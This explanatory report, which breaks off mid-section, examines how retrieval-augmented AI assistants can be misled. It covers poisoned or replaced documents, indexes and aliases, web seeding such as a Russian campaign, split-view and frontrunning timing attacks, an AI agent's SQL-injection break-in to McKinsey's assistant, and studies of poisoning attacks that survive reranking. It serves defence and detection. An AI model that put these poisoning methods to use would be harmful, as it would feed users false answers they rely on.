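# Replacing the documents and indexes behind AI answers: how it spreads misinformation and how it can be detected

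## What is a retrieval-augmented system, and which parts of it can be replaced?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that the system fetches from a document store when the question arrives. Without retrieval, the model has only its training data, which ends at a fixed date and does not include an organisation's internal files. RAG supplies recent and private material without retraining the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the design and its name. Its system connected a text-generating model to an index of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of about 100 words each.

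Researchers presented the replaceable index as an advantage of these systems from the start. Lewis and colleagues asked their system who held each of 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With an index of the 2016 Wikipedia, it named the 2016 office-holder 70% of the time. When they switched to a 2018 index without retraining the model, it named the 2018 office-holder 68% of the time.

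Whoever can change the documents or the index can therefore change the answers, for honest or dishonest purposes. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker doesn't need to change the model or the prompt the user sees. Of the 64 attack studies it collected, 42 describe attacks that act mainly on the stored material before retrieval begins. Research papers call this knowledge corruption or corpus poisoning. The corpus is the collection of documents the system can retrieve from, and a poisoned document is one that somebody added or altered to make the system give a false answer. "Staged replacement", which is not an established term, means changing in steps what a system retrieves, either a few documents at a time or by preparing an altered corpus or index and then making it live.

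A hypothetical city has a benefits assistant that answers questions from 10,000 rules, forms, leaflets and old notices. One rule gives people on housing support 30 days to report a change of income. Somebody changes the 30 to 60. The altered document is one of 10,000 and reads as fluently as before. A tenant who asks the assistant on day 40 is told there are 20 days left, although the deadline passed 10 days ago.

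The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the British government's chatbot as a conversational RAG system. The chatbot draws on tens of thousands of pages of official guidance, according to Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access*, and benefits were among the most requested subjects in early trials.

### One question, from document to answer

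Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) calls this phase offline indexing, to distinguish it from the online phase that produces answers. During indexing, the city's software collects the documents, converts each web page or PDF to plain text, and cuts the text into chunks, the short passages that the system stores and retrieves as units.

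Converting a document for storage already changes its text. *FRAGATA* (Paramés-Estévez, Filloy-Montesino and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for searching twenty years of support tickets at a Spanish supercomputing centre. Before splitting a ticket into overlapping chunks, the system removes e-mail headers, signatures and quoted earlier messages so that the same information doesn't appear several times.

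An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The system stores the embeddings and the chunks' identifiers in an index, a searchable structure that determines which chunks the system retrieves for a question.

In a live service, the cycle keeps repeating. According to *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025), the GOV.UK Chat software, as of March 2025, read each newly published item from a queue and split it into chunks. The *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* mentions continuous refreshing and a filter that removes pages likely to contain personal data before they reach the database. An edit to a published page can reach the assistant without a separate release.

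Now the tenant asks how long there is to report a pay rise. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector, the retriever compares it with the stored embeddings, and the k nearest chunks come back (the "top k", where k is often somewhere between 3 and 10). The software puts those chunks into the prompt beside the question, and the model writes its answer. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, write the whole process as one function:

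y = G(q, R(q, C))

Here q is the question, C the corpus, R the retriever, G the generating model and y the answer; R and G each have their own settings. The corpus appears only inside R, so the model reads only the few chunks that the retriever returns, not all of the city's 10,000 documents. If one of those chunks gives the wrong deadline, the prompt may contain nothing else to contradict it. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) splits the same path into eight steps and places the threat to the corpus's integrity at the third, where documents become vectors in a database.

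"Nearest" usually means highest cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) notes that many systems scale every vector to length 1 in advance, so the top line alone gives the similarity.

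Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers (384 in FRAGATA), but three are enough to show a ranking. Let the embedding of the tenant's question be (3, 4, 0), which has length 5.

| Chunk | Embedding | Length | q · d | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a change of income | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 14 | 14 / 15 = 0.933 |
| How to use the online reporting form | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 10 | 10 / 15 = 0.667 |
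| Parking permits for residents | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 12 | 12 / 25 = 0.480 |

With k = 2, the deadline chunk and the form chunk enter the prompt and the parking chunk stays out.

Suppose the change from 30 to 60 days moves the first embedding from (2, 2, 1) to (2, 2, 1.1). Its similarity drops from 0.933 to 0.923, and it still ranks first by a wide margin. These figures are invented, but there is evidence that embeddings capture numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions, each with two candidate answers that differed only in a number. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used synthetic financial sentences, so the result applies to a benefits rule only by analogy, but it suggests that a chunk with the wrong deadline will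 rank about where the right one did.

### The parts that can change

The deadline exists in several places at once, and each can change while the others stay as they were.

| Part | What it holds | How the assistant could come to answer "60 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Source document | The page or file as the department published it | The page itself reads 60, and later copies follow at the next update |
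| Extracted text | The plain text that the converter took from the page | The page reads 30, but the text passed on for chunking reads 60 |
| Chunk record | The chunk's text, with its identifier, date, department and similar labels | The stored passage reads 60 although the page and the extracted text read 30 |
| Embedding | The vector that stands for the chunk in searches | The current chunk keeps its words, but its vector lies far from the question, and an obsolete notice outranks it |
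| Index | The structure of embeddings and identifiers | The current chunk is missing, and the search returns the next best one |
| Live pointer | The name or setting that tells the application which index to query | The application queries another index, in which the rule reads 60 |
| Caches | Saved search results or answers for repeated questions | An old answer keeps coming back after staff have corrected the chunk |
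| Retrieval settings | The value of k, filters, the choice of embedding model | A filter by date or department shuts out the current page and lets an old one in |

The assistant usually reads a stored copy of the city's web page rather than opening the page itself, so the copy can be wrong while the page is right. According to migration instructions from Qdrant, which makes a vector database, the stored record usually contains the text that the embedding was made from. FRAGATA also rebuilds its documents from a store kept with the index, without going back to the full data file.

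Embeddings can also fail to match their text. A small device may take so long to compute them that the publisher does it instead and ships the results. In one test by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, took about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages. They point out that retrieval uses only the vectors, so text that passes every review can still lose its place in the ranking if its vector doesn't match. Many databases then compress the vectors, which makes a mismatch harder to spot.

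The pointer is the smallest part in the table, but changing it has the largest effect. Database makers call it an alias. Weaviate's *Zero-downtime collection migration with aliases* compares it to a symbolic link in a file system. The application always uses the same name, and the database routes each request to whichever collection that name currently stands for. The first use listed in Apache Solr's *Aliases* is switching to a newly built index in one indivisible step, without downtime. Changing the alias can therefore make the assistant answer from a different set of documents while all 10,000 of the city's files remain unchanged on disk.

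### Four kinds of change

Adding a document leaves everything else in place. If a leaflet that gives 60 days is added to the corpus, the page that gives 30 days is still there, and the two compete for places in the top k. Neglect causes the same conflict, as in the knowledge bases Kim and colleagues cite that hold an outdated manual alongside its replacement.

An in-place edit changes an existing document or record but keeps its name and position. The city's count stays at 10,000, and no new title appears in any list. In the index, the usual operation is an "upsert" (update or insert). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as deleting all of the document's existing chunks, cutting the new text into chunks, embedding them, and inserting them. This keeps outdated chunks from remaining in the index, but it also removes the 30-day chunk, so only a version stored elsewhere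 can show that it existed.

Swapping replaces the whole corpus or the whole index at once. The most common legitimate reason is a better embedding model, since vectors from the old and new models are not comparable. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice as re-encoding the corpus, building a second index beside the first, validating it, switching the traffic to it and retiring the old one. Re-encoding hundreds of millions of documents takes days of accelerator time. FRAGATA does something similar on a smaller scale when new tickets arrive. It writes the extended index to a staging location, checks it again, promotes it in one step and keeps the previous index as a dated backup. A change of embedding model alters every vector in the store, so a new vector does not help identify one altered passage among 10,000.

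The last kind, restoring an old version, needs no forged text. If the city's deadline was 60 days until last year, last year's index gives the wrong answer from genuine documents. Restoring is also the normal fix when an update goes wrong, and with an alias it takes one command to point the name back at the earlier collection. Old material can also return by accident. Qdrant warns that if someone deletes a record during a migration before it has been copied, the deletion can fail in the new collection and the copying process can then add the withdrawn record.

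Someone who wanted to mislead the city's tenants would use the same four operations as the staff who maintain the assistant. Kim and colleagues observe that in real deployments neither the corpus nor the settings stay fixed. At the scientific facility described in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), a scheduled job compares every record with its last known state each day and updates whatever has changed. *LiveVectorLake* (Prajapati, 2026) reprocessed 10 to 15% of the content at each update of a 100-document test corpus. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) note in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* that updating the corpus and its index is often the only practical way to keep a device without a network connection current. An alarm triggered by any change to the store would therefore go off every day. It is more useful to know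 who made the change, with what authority, and whether the new text is true, but none of this can be learned from the command itself.

### Hashes, signatures, manifests and diffs

Defenders start with four tools, all of which come from ordinary software practice.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. Changing a deadline in the file from "30 days" to "60 days" produces a completely different hash. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical, but different hashes show only that something differs, which could be the deadline or a stray space.

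A signature ties a hash to a publisher. The publisher combines the hash with a secret key to produce a short value, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the owner of the secret key signed the exact bytes that were hashed. *Zirah* (2026), which describes a hardware signing device, explains that renaming a signed file doesn't break the signature, because the check uses the file's content, but that opening the file in an editor and saving it again does, because the result is no longer the file that the publisher signed.

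A manifest lists the files in a release with their hashes, and the publisher usually signs the list, so one signature covers all 10,000 documents. The same method protects a knowledge pack, which is a versioned and signed bundle of documents and their index that a system receives as an update. The pack's manifest also lists the operations to carry out (add, supersede, delete). A valid signature shows that the bytes came from an authorised publisher and have not changed since signing. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis stress that a correctly signed pack can still contain poisoned passages. If a city employee types 60 and the release process signs the result, every hash matches and the signature is valid.

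A diff lists the differences between two versions of a text, a store or a set of search results. It needs a baseline, which is the approved earlier version. For the altered rule, a line-by-line diff shows one sentence removed and another added, identical except for a number, and a reader who knows the rule will spot the change in seconds. But the diff has to compare versions of the layer that was altered. If the 60 appears only in the chunk record, a diff of the city's source pages will show no changes.

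## Who could replace a corpus or index in stages, and has it happened?

How much of the city's corpus someone can replace depends on what they can edit. A stranger with a website can only publish pages and hope the city's software collects them. Someone with write access to the database can change the stored passages directly, and whoever controls the live pointer can swap the whole index at once. The benefits assistant can end up giving a wrong deadline in at least six ways.

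| Who makes the change | Access they need | What the city's administrator would see |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who writes or edits public pages | None to the city's systems, only a page that its software collects | A scheduled collection that picked up new or changed pages, as it always does |
| An employee with editing rights | An ordinary account in the publishing system | A routine edit under a real name, perhaps with an approval |
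| Someone who has taken over a supplier's release process | The supplier's build system or signing key | A new version from the usual source, with matching hashes and a valid signature |
| An intruder in the database | A stolen password, or a software flaw that permits writing | Unchanged source files and, at most, an odd entry in the database's own log |
| The operator of the assistant | Administrator rights, which it already has | A planned rebuild or a change of alias |
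| The institution that owns the source pages | Its own website | An official page with a new "last updated" date |

In five of the six cases, the administrator sees no sign of a break-in. Making the changes in stages makes even the intruder's harder to notice. At the rate of change in the LiveVectorLake test, each update would alter 1,000 to 1,500 of the city's 10,000 documents, so ten false documents would make up at most 1% of the changes.

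### Why timing matters

An outsider can't choose which pages the city's software collects, but may be able to control what a page contains when the software collects it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to exploit this. It covers datasets used to train models rather than documents that a finished model looks up, but the same weakness exists wherever software builds a retrieval corpus from web addresses.

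In split-view poisoning, the content changes after somebody has reviewed it. Publishers of large image datasets often release only a list of web addresses with captions, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. The people who compile the list see one version of each image, but users download the images again, sometimes years later. In between, a website's owner may let its domain name expire, and anyone can then buy the name and put something else at the same address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023 about $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the 408 million images in LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 images. They bought some lapsed domains, served error messages instead of pictures, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

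The city could have the same problem if its assistant also collects advice pages from local charities. A staff member approves a charity's page. The charity later closes, its domain lapses, and a stranger buys the domain. The nightly collection keeps fetching the same address, and the administrator sees a successful download from an approved source.

Frontrunning needs only a few minutes of control. Here the attacker edits a page just before somebody takes a snapshot of it, so that the false text gets into the copy even if moderators soon remove it from the page. If the copying software reaches the page at time t, and moderators need a period Δ to undo a false edit, an edit made at time e ends up in the copy when

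t − Δ ≤ e ≤ t

Wikipedia was the main example. Volunteers there revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, which protects readers of the live site. But developers normally work from the official snapshots, which in 2022 began on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that if volunteers revert a false edit a minute after the snapshot captures it, the edit stays in that snapshot for good. Lewis and colleagues built their 2020 retrieval index from a Wikipedia snapshot.

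Suppose the city's software copies a volunteer-run advice wiki at 02:00 every night, and the volunteers take 30 minutes to undo a false edit. An edit made at a random time of day has a 30 in 1,440 chance, or about 2%, of being copied. An edit made at 01:45 is certain to be copied. The wiki is correct again by 02:15, but the assistant gives the wrong deadline until the next copy, almost 24 hours later. An administrator who checks the wiki that morning finds nothing wrong. The wiki's edit history still shows the false edit, but only someone who knows when the copy was made can tell from it that the edit was copied.

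Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the domain-buying method and found none. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, one domain fitted the pattern of a new owner and changed images, but it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They also checked LAION-400M about five months after its release and found that 175 million images no longer closely matched their original versions. None of the few thousand domains they sampled looked malicious, which suggests that much web content changes for innocent reasons.

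These findings describe the web of 2022 and 2023, and some of the gaps have since narrowed. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, which let a downloader compare each item with a hash from the time of review. But three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no such hashes. To counter frontrunning, the researchers recommended taking snapshots in random order or holding back new text until moderators have time to act.

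A bigger change for retrieval is that many assistants now search the live web when a question arrives. Attackers then have no snapshot to target, and an old hash is of little use for checking a page that its owner is supposed to keep up to date. Systems that take in each page as it is published, as GOV.UK Chat did in March 2025, also remove the advantage of good timing, because they pick up corrections as quickly as false edits.

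### A Russian campaign in the search results

Seeding the open web is the route with the most evidence of real use. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) summarises *GEO for Geopolitics*, a July 2026 report by Miller, Hannah Perry and Flynn Devine for the British think tank Demos. GEO, or generative engine optimisation, is the business of getting clients' content into AI answers, and Miller counts more than 50 companies that offer it. The report concerns the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. According to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded the foundation in 2021, and the United States and the European Union have both sanctioned it.

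The researchers picked 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, according to Al Jazeera's *باحثون للجزيرة نت*, an Arabic article based on interviews with them. They turned the claims into 600 questions in English, French and German, worded as ordinary users might ask them, and put them to five models, which gave 3,000 answers. About 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claim to some degree, and 30.9% discussed it without warning about where it came from. The remaining 16.6%, roughly 500 answers, treated the foundation's material in a way that could serve the campaign.

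That last group includes both answers that endorsed a false story and answers that presented it as one legitimate view among several. Nilsson-Julien gives an example of endorsement in which Mistral Small 3.2, a model from the French company Mistral, supported the claim that cryptocurrency mining by President Zelensky's circle caused Ukraine's power shortages, and cited an "investigation" by the foundation.

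Al Jazeera reports that Grok 4.20 fully debunked the claims in more than half of its answers, while Mistral Small rarely exposed the nature of the source. GPT-4.1 Mini lent the foundation credibility in 12% of its answers, the highest rate of the five models. OpenAI replied that it had retired this model and had offered it only to developers, never in ChatGPT. Mistral also replied that the raw model in the test differs from its finished product. Both replies are reasonable up to a point. The test measured particular models under particular settings, and the 16.6% is an average over all five, so it is a poor guide to what any one user would see.

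flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a very hostile blog post about the report, raises the harder objection that the test can't separate retrieval from memory. A model may repeat a false story because it just found it through search, or because the story was in its training data. Demos found 437 different links to the campaign's network of sites in the answers, which suggests that search played a part, but a link doesn't prove that the model took the claim from that page. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would have helped settle this.

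The blog post is also persuasive on one piece of the evidence for deliberate targeting. Miller reports that 98% of the audited pages gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. flyingpenguin replies that a common website plugin applies this setting by default and that Demos has it on its own site. The web page for Demos' *Epistemic Security* (2026), published a month later, does carry the setting, so its presence is weak evidence of intent. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* provides better evidence that somebody in Russia has such a plan. It describes leaked documents whose stated aim includes shaping what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine and NATO's role. The documents support the general suspicion, but they don't show how this foundation set up its pages.

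Other tests of Russian influence have produced very different rates. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. Researchers in Manchester and Bern later found a rate of 5%, according to flyingpenguin. They saw links to the network in 8% of answers, usually with a warning. The links almost always appeared when the question matched a story that no other site carried. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found the network named as a source for only two of 30 questions, even though the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year.

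*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), is at the other extreme. GDI commissioned a test that asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, which researchers call data voids. Each model gave 128 answers, and about 70% of each model's answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites.

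Much of the variation between these rates probably comes from the choice of questions. A retriever returns the passages closest to the query, even if they are poor. A propaganda article on a well-reported subject has to compete with hundreds of other articles for a few places in the prompt, but one about a story its publisher invented may have no competitors. If so, the volume of propaganda matters less than the lack of better sources, and each test's rate applies only to the kind of question the testers asked. The GDI result also suggests that the problem is not limited to old or small models.

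### Seeding the web and swapping an index

The owners of the Russian sites added material to a web they don't control. In the notation of Kim and colleagues, where C is the corpus and D is the set of false pages, this seeding gives the retriever C ∪ D, which is everything that was there before plus the new pages. Swapping a private index gives the retriever a different corpus, C′. Whoever prepared C′ decided what to leave out, which could include the city's page with the 30-day rule.

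Seeding reaches further because one false page can turn up in every assistant that searches the web, but it depends on rankings that other companies control. A swap affects only one service and requires access that most outsiders don't have, but it gives the attacker control over everything that service can find.

Outsiders can find evidence of seeding more easily than evidence of swapping. Demos could collect 437 links because the pages were public. If someone swapped the city's index, the tenant would see only a fluent answer. Only the city would have the old index, the record of the alias change and the database log, and only if it had kept them. Public reports therefore probably contain far more cases of seeding than of swapping, whatever the true proportions are.

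### Employees and suppliers

An employee with editing rights can change documents without bypassing any controls. The publishing system records a name, a time and perhaps an approver, but those entries look the same whether the employee mistyped a number, misread a new regulation or meant to mislead. Evidence outside the log could distinguish these cases, such as a request for the change from the department responsible for the rule. Someone who alters three pages a week for a year also looks much like a colleague doing the job properly.

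Taking over a supplier has a wider effect. If the city receives its housing rules as a knowledge pack from a national publisher, so do many other cities. An attacker who alters a document before the publisher signs the pack doesn't need access to any city's systems, because each city's software will find the signature valid and install the update. Comparing hashes with a neighbouring city would reveal a false pack sent to only one of them, but not one sent to both.

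### The break-in at McKinsey's assistant

Lilli, the internal AI assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey, answers questions from the firm's more than 43,000 employees using its own research. The security start-up CodeWall reports in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that its autonomous AI agent got into Lilli's production database on 28 February 2026, within two hours and without a password. The agent found 22 access points that didn't require a login. One was vulnerable to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which the database runs part of a user's input as a command. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that the attempt cost about $20 in AI usage.

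CodeWall says the flaw allowed both reading and writing. The database held 46.5 million chat messages and Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that the software gives the model with every question. The agent also reached 3.68 million document chunks, which CodeWall lists separately from the main database and describes as readable. CodeWall doesn't say that the agent could write to these chunks, or report that it changed any chunk or prompt. The company says it limited its testing to confirming each weakness.

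In the rest of its account, CodeWall argues that an attacker could have rewritten the system prompts with one database command, and that consultants would then have received subtly altered financial models or recommendations from a tool they trusted. That follows if the write access was as broad as CodeWall says. CodeWall also claims that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", which is too strong as a general rule. A file-monitoring tool would miss the change, but a database with audit logging switched on would record the command.

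McKinsey told The Stack that it had confirmed the vulnerability promptly and fixed it within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. This seems to conflict with the start-up's description of tens of millions of messages about strategy and client work. Both accounts may be true if the agent counted and sampled records without opening client material, but neither company has published enough to check.

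CodeWall also has a commercial interest in its account, since it sells automated security testing and ends the account with an invitation to prospective customers. However, its founder told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the text before publication, and McKinsey doesn't dispute that the flaw existed. There is therefore good evidence that CodeWall got in and that the flaw was fixed, but only CodeWall's word for the full extent of the write access.

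If an attacker had altered Lilli's chunks, the firm's original research files would not have changed. McKinsey's then technology chief told The Stack in 2025 that Lilli cites its source documents, so a consultant who opened the cited file could have noticed that the passage didn't match. Comparing the two would not reveal an altered system prompt, because the cited documents and the stored passages would still agree.

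The case shows that an outsider could reach the private store of a rich, security-conscious firm whose own scanners had found no problem there in more than two years. Neither this case nor the Russian campaign involved a swapped index. The Russian operators added public pages and did not need to enter anyone's database.

### When the owner makes the change

The operator of an assistant can make all the changes an intruder can, and can schedule them. If the city's IT department points the alias at last year's index, the log records an authorised command from an authorised account, whether the department wanted to undo a bad update or bring back a more convenient rule. If a second person had to approve the switch, they would know it had happened, but they could learn little about its effect from the index's name.

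An institution that rewrites its own official pages needs even less. Suppose the city changes the page from 30 days to 60 because the council has extended the deadline. The assistant should then answer 60. Now suppose the rule is still 30 days, but an official has changed the page to make a backlog of late reports look smaller. The page is just as official, the collection software picks it up the same way, and the assistant repeats it with a correct citation. The administrator of the index has no technical reason to object to either edit.

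People outside the institution can sometimes tell the two apart, because they may hold an older copy of the page or the text of the regulation itself. To link a rewritten page to a change in an assistant's answers, they would need both versions of the page and dated answers to the same question from before and after the edit. A tenant who received the wrong deadline in March would rarely have saved the answer the assistant gave in February. Lewis and colleagues had equivalent evidence in their experiment because they controlled both indexes and asked the questions themselves. Neither Demos nor CodeWall looked at this route.

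## How far do the answers follow when the evidence is changed?

A false passage in the city's corpus has no effect on a tenant until two things happen: the retriever returns the passage for the tenant's question, and the model bases its answer on it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The generation condition is about acceptance: when the model reads the false passage, it produces the false answer. The chance of a false answer is roughly a product:

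P(false answer) = P(returned) × P(accepted, once returned)

If the retriever returns the altered deadline for 90 of 100 tenants who ask, and the model repeats it in half of those cases, 45 tenants get the wrong date. If either rate is close to zero, almost nobody does. The two rates can differ widely. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which the retriever returned meaningless text, optimised only to match the question, for at least 99% of questions, but the models gave the attacker's answer to no more than 10% of them.

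A document added to the corpus has to rank in the top k to be retrieved, whereas an in-place edit takes the place the original already had. Deng and colleagues' tests suggest that changing a number barely moves an embedding, so the retriever will probably return the 60-day rule about as often as it returned the 30-day rule. The edit also removes the true passage. It replaces the true page d with the altered page d′, so the corpus C becomes (C \ {d}) ∪ {d′}. Whether a publisher has signed the altered page makes no difference to either condition.

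### From five added texts to one

Most attack studies have measured additions. Zou and colleagues gave the problem its formal statement. Their attacker can add documents but can't read the corpus or query the model. The attacker picks M questions, chooses a false answer aᵢ for each question qᵢ, and looks for a set of false texts Γ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(1/M) × Σ 1[ G(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, C ∪ Γ)) = aᵢ ]

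G and R are the generating model and the retriever, as before. The bracket equals 1 when the system's answer matches the attacker's and 0 otherwise, so the expression gives the attack success rate. With five false texts per question, that rate was about 90%. It reached 97% on Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions, in a corpus of 2,681,468 genuine texts.

Five false texts among 2.7 million can affect an answer because the model receives only the top k passages. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 of these questions and found that, for most, fewer than three of the five passages retrieved were relevant, so five false texts can easily outnumber the relevant ones. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, adds one text per question, which presents the correct answer as out of date. It succeeded for 84 to 98% of questions across three question sets and four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.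 When they limited PoisonedRAG to one text as well, it succeeded for 48 to 83%. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference to CorruptRAG.

Reading the documents for signs of tampering didn't help much. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to pick out the poisoned texts, it caught 10% of CorruptRAG's texts and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. A list of newly added documents would have included all the poisoned ones.

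### Altering passages after retrieval

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured only whether a model accepts altered evidence. The experiment changed passages after the retriever had chosen them and before the model read them, so the altered text always reached the model. Someone could do the same to a live system by tampering with a cache or editing its document store in place. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to run on a computer with 8 GB of memory. It read three passages per question, mostly from a public fact-checking dataset. A simple program replaced a name, changed a number or inserted a negation. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages or reply that it didn't have enough information.

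Fasolino collected 1,911 answers: 1,323 from the main experiment and 147 from each of four control groups. The main measure is the fooled rate:

fooled rate = (runs right with clean passages but not with altered ones) / (runs right with clean passages)

| Passages actually altered | Fooled rate (95% interval) | Answers declining to commit | Answers repeating a false value | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
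| None | 0.4% (0.0 to 1.3%) | 31.3% | 0.0% | 418 |
| One | 35.7% (25.0 to 47.6%) | 34.8% | 10.8% | 511 |
| Two | 54.0% (40.1 to 66.5%) | 46.0% | 23.5% | 289 |
| Three | 72.0% (51.5 to 92.0%) | 62.9% | 15.2% | 105 |

The top row shows runs in which the program found nothing it could change in the passage. The model therefore read unaltered text under otherwise identical conditions, and almost none of its answers were wrong.

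The table gives a rough idea of what replacing documents in stages could do. Suppose the city's deadline appears in the rule, in a leaflet and in the notes to a form, and somebody changes one of them each month. The tenant's question would then move down the table as more passages were altered. However, the rise from 35.7% to 72.0% doesn't measure this effect precisely, because the rows contain different mixes of questions. The program could alter three passages only for questions where all three had something to alter.

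An answer can count as fooled without repeating a false value. With three altered passages, the fooled rate was 72.0%, but only 15.2% of answers repeated a false value, while 62.9% declined to commit. A tenant who is told that there isn't enough information can ring the benefits office, but one who is told "60 days" may miss the deadline. An answer that declines to commit can still show the reader the false value. Of the answers that repeated a false value, 57.6% also declined to commit, typically by quoting the altered passage and then calling the evidence insufficient.

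The kind of alteration also mattered. Answers repeated a false name or number in 15.2% of runs and an inserted negation in 1.1%, although the scoring probably missed some negations. When all three passages contained a changed number, every answer repeated one. That setup is the closest match to the city's deadline, but it was used in only about nine runs.

The controls help explain why altered passages had so much effect. With clean passages, the model answered 77.6% of questions correctly. With no passages and a prompt to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% correctly. With three true passages on unrelated subjects, it declined to answer all 147 questions. Fasolino concludes that when the model is told to answer only from the passages, they replace its own knowledge instead of competing with it. Nothing else in the process can then contradict a false passage. The questions were about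 well-known subjects, and Fasolino notes that the results might differ for facts outside the model's training data. One city's reporting deadline is probably such a fact.

These figures replace those in an earlier version of the paper, which contained a programming error. The old program calculated the number of passages to alter, m, as

m = max(1, ⌊kp⌋)

where k is the number of passages, p is the share to alter, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With k = 3 and p = 0 the result is 1, so the supposedly clean baseline contained an altered passage. Fasolino withdrew that baseline and three claims. One was a headline drop in accuracy from 77.9% to 43.5%, which mixed the effect of tampering with a difference between two groups of runs. Another was a ranking of the three kinds of alteration. Asked to alter all three passages, the program managed it in 37% of cases for negations but only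 6% for numbers, so the ranking had compared unequal amounts of tampering. The paper had also reported that unsupported answers became rarer under attack, but its scoring had counted every refusal as supported.

Fasolino also now puts less weight on refusals as a warning sign, since useless retrieval also produces them. The new version still covers only 37 distinct questions and one small model, and nobody checked the automatic scoring. The contrast between the top row and the others is strong evidence that altered passages change answers, but the percentages could be quite different in another system.

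### What chunking and reranking stop

Many live systems include a reranker, which the early attack studies left out. This second model reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates, and only the top few go into the prompt. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the PoisonedRAG attack on a system with only a retriever, where it succeeded for 84 to 93% of questions, depending on the model and the question set. When they added chunking and reranking, success fell to between 12 and 17%.

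They attribute the drop to chunking, which splits up a document that the attack tuned as a whole to resemble the question. With chunks of 128 characters, the best chunk typically kept only 32% of the document's similarity to the question, compared with about 71% for chunks of 512 characters. Rerankers also prefer passages that answer the question directly and make sense on their own. Even 512 characters is a little shorter than the 100-word passages that Lewis and colleagues used, so systems with longer chunks may get less protection.

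The protection didn't last when Nie and colleagues wrote texts to survive the whole pipeline, including chunking and reranking. The attack's success rate returned to between 89 and 96%. They needed access to open models similar to the target's reranker, but not to the target itself.

Retrieval without a reranker does little to keep out planted documents. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, added one document worded to match each question and checked only whether it reached the top ten. With a retriever that combined word matching and meaning, it reached the top ten for all 300 questions in one scientific collection and for 89% of 323 in another. The added document rarely pushed out the true evidence. In the first collection, the share of questions with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell only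 from 66.3% to 64.7%. So after most additions of this kind, the model can still receive contradictory documents if the true evidence was retrieved before. An in-place edit replaces the original text, so the contradiction can appear only if another document repeats the true rule.

### Does this protect against edits to trusted documents?

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, came closer to testing in-place edits. They altered existing product descriptions, rebuilt the index and ran the full pipeline, using Qwen3-8B both to rerank the results and to write the answer. The edits were meant to make a shopping assistant recommend a product, and many contained instructions to the model, so the study tested promotion rather than false facts.

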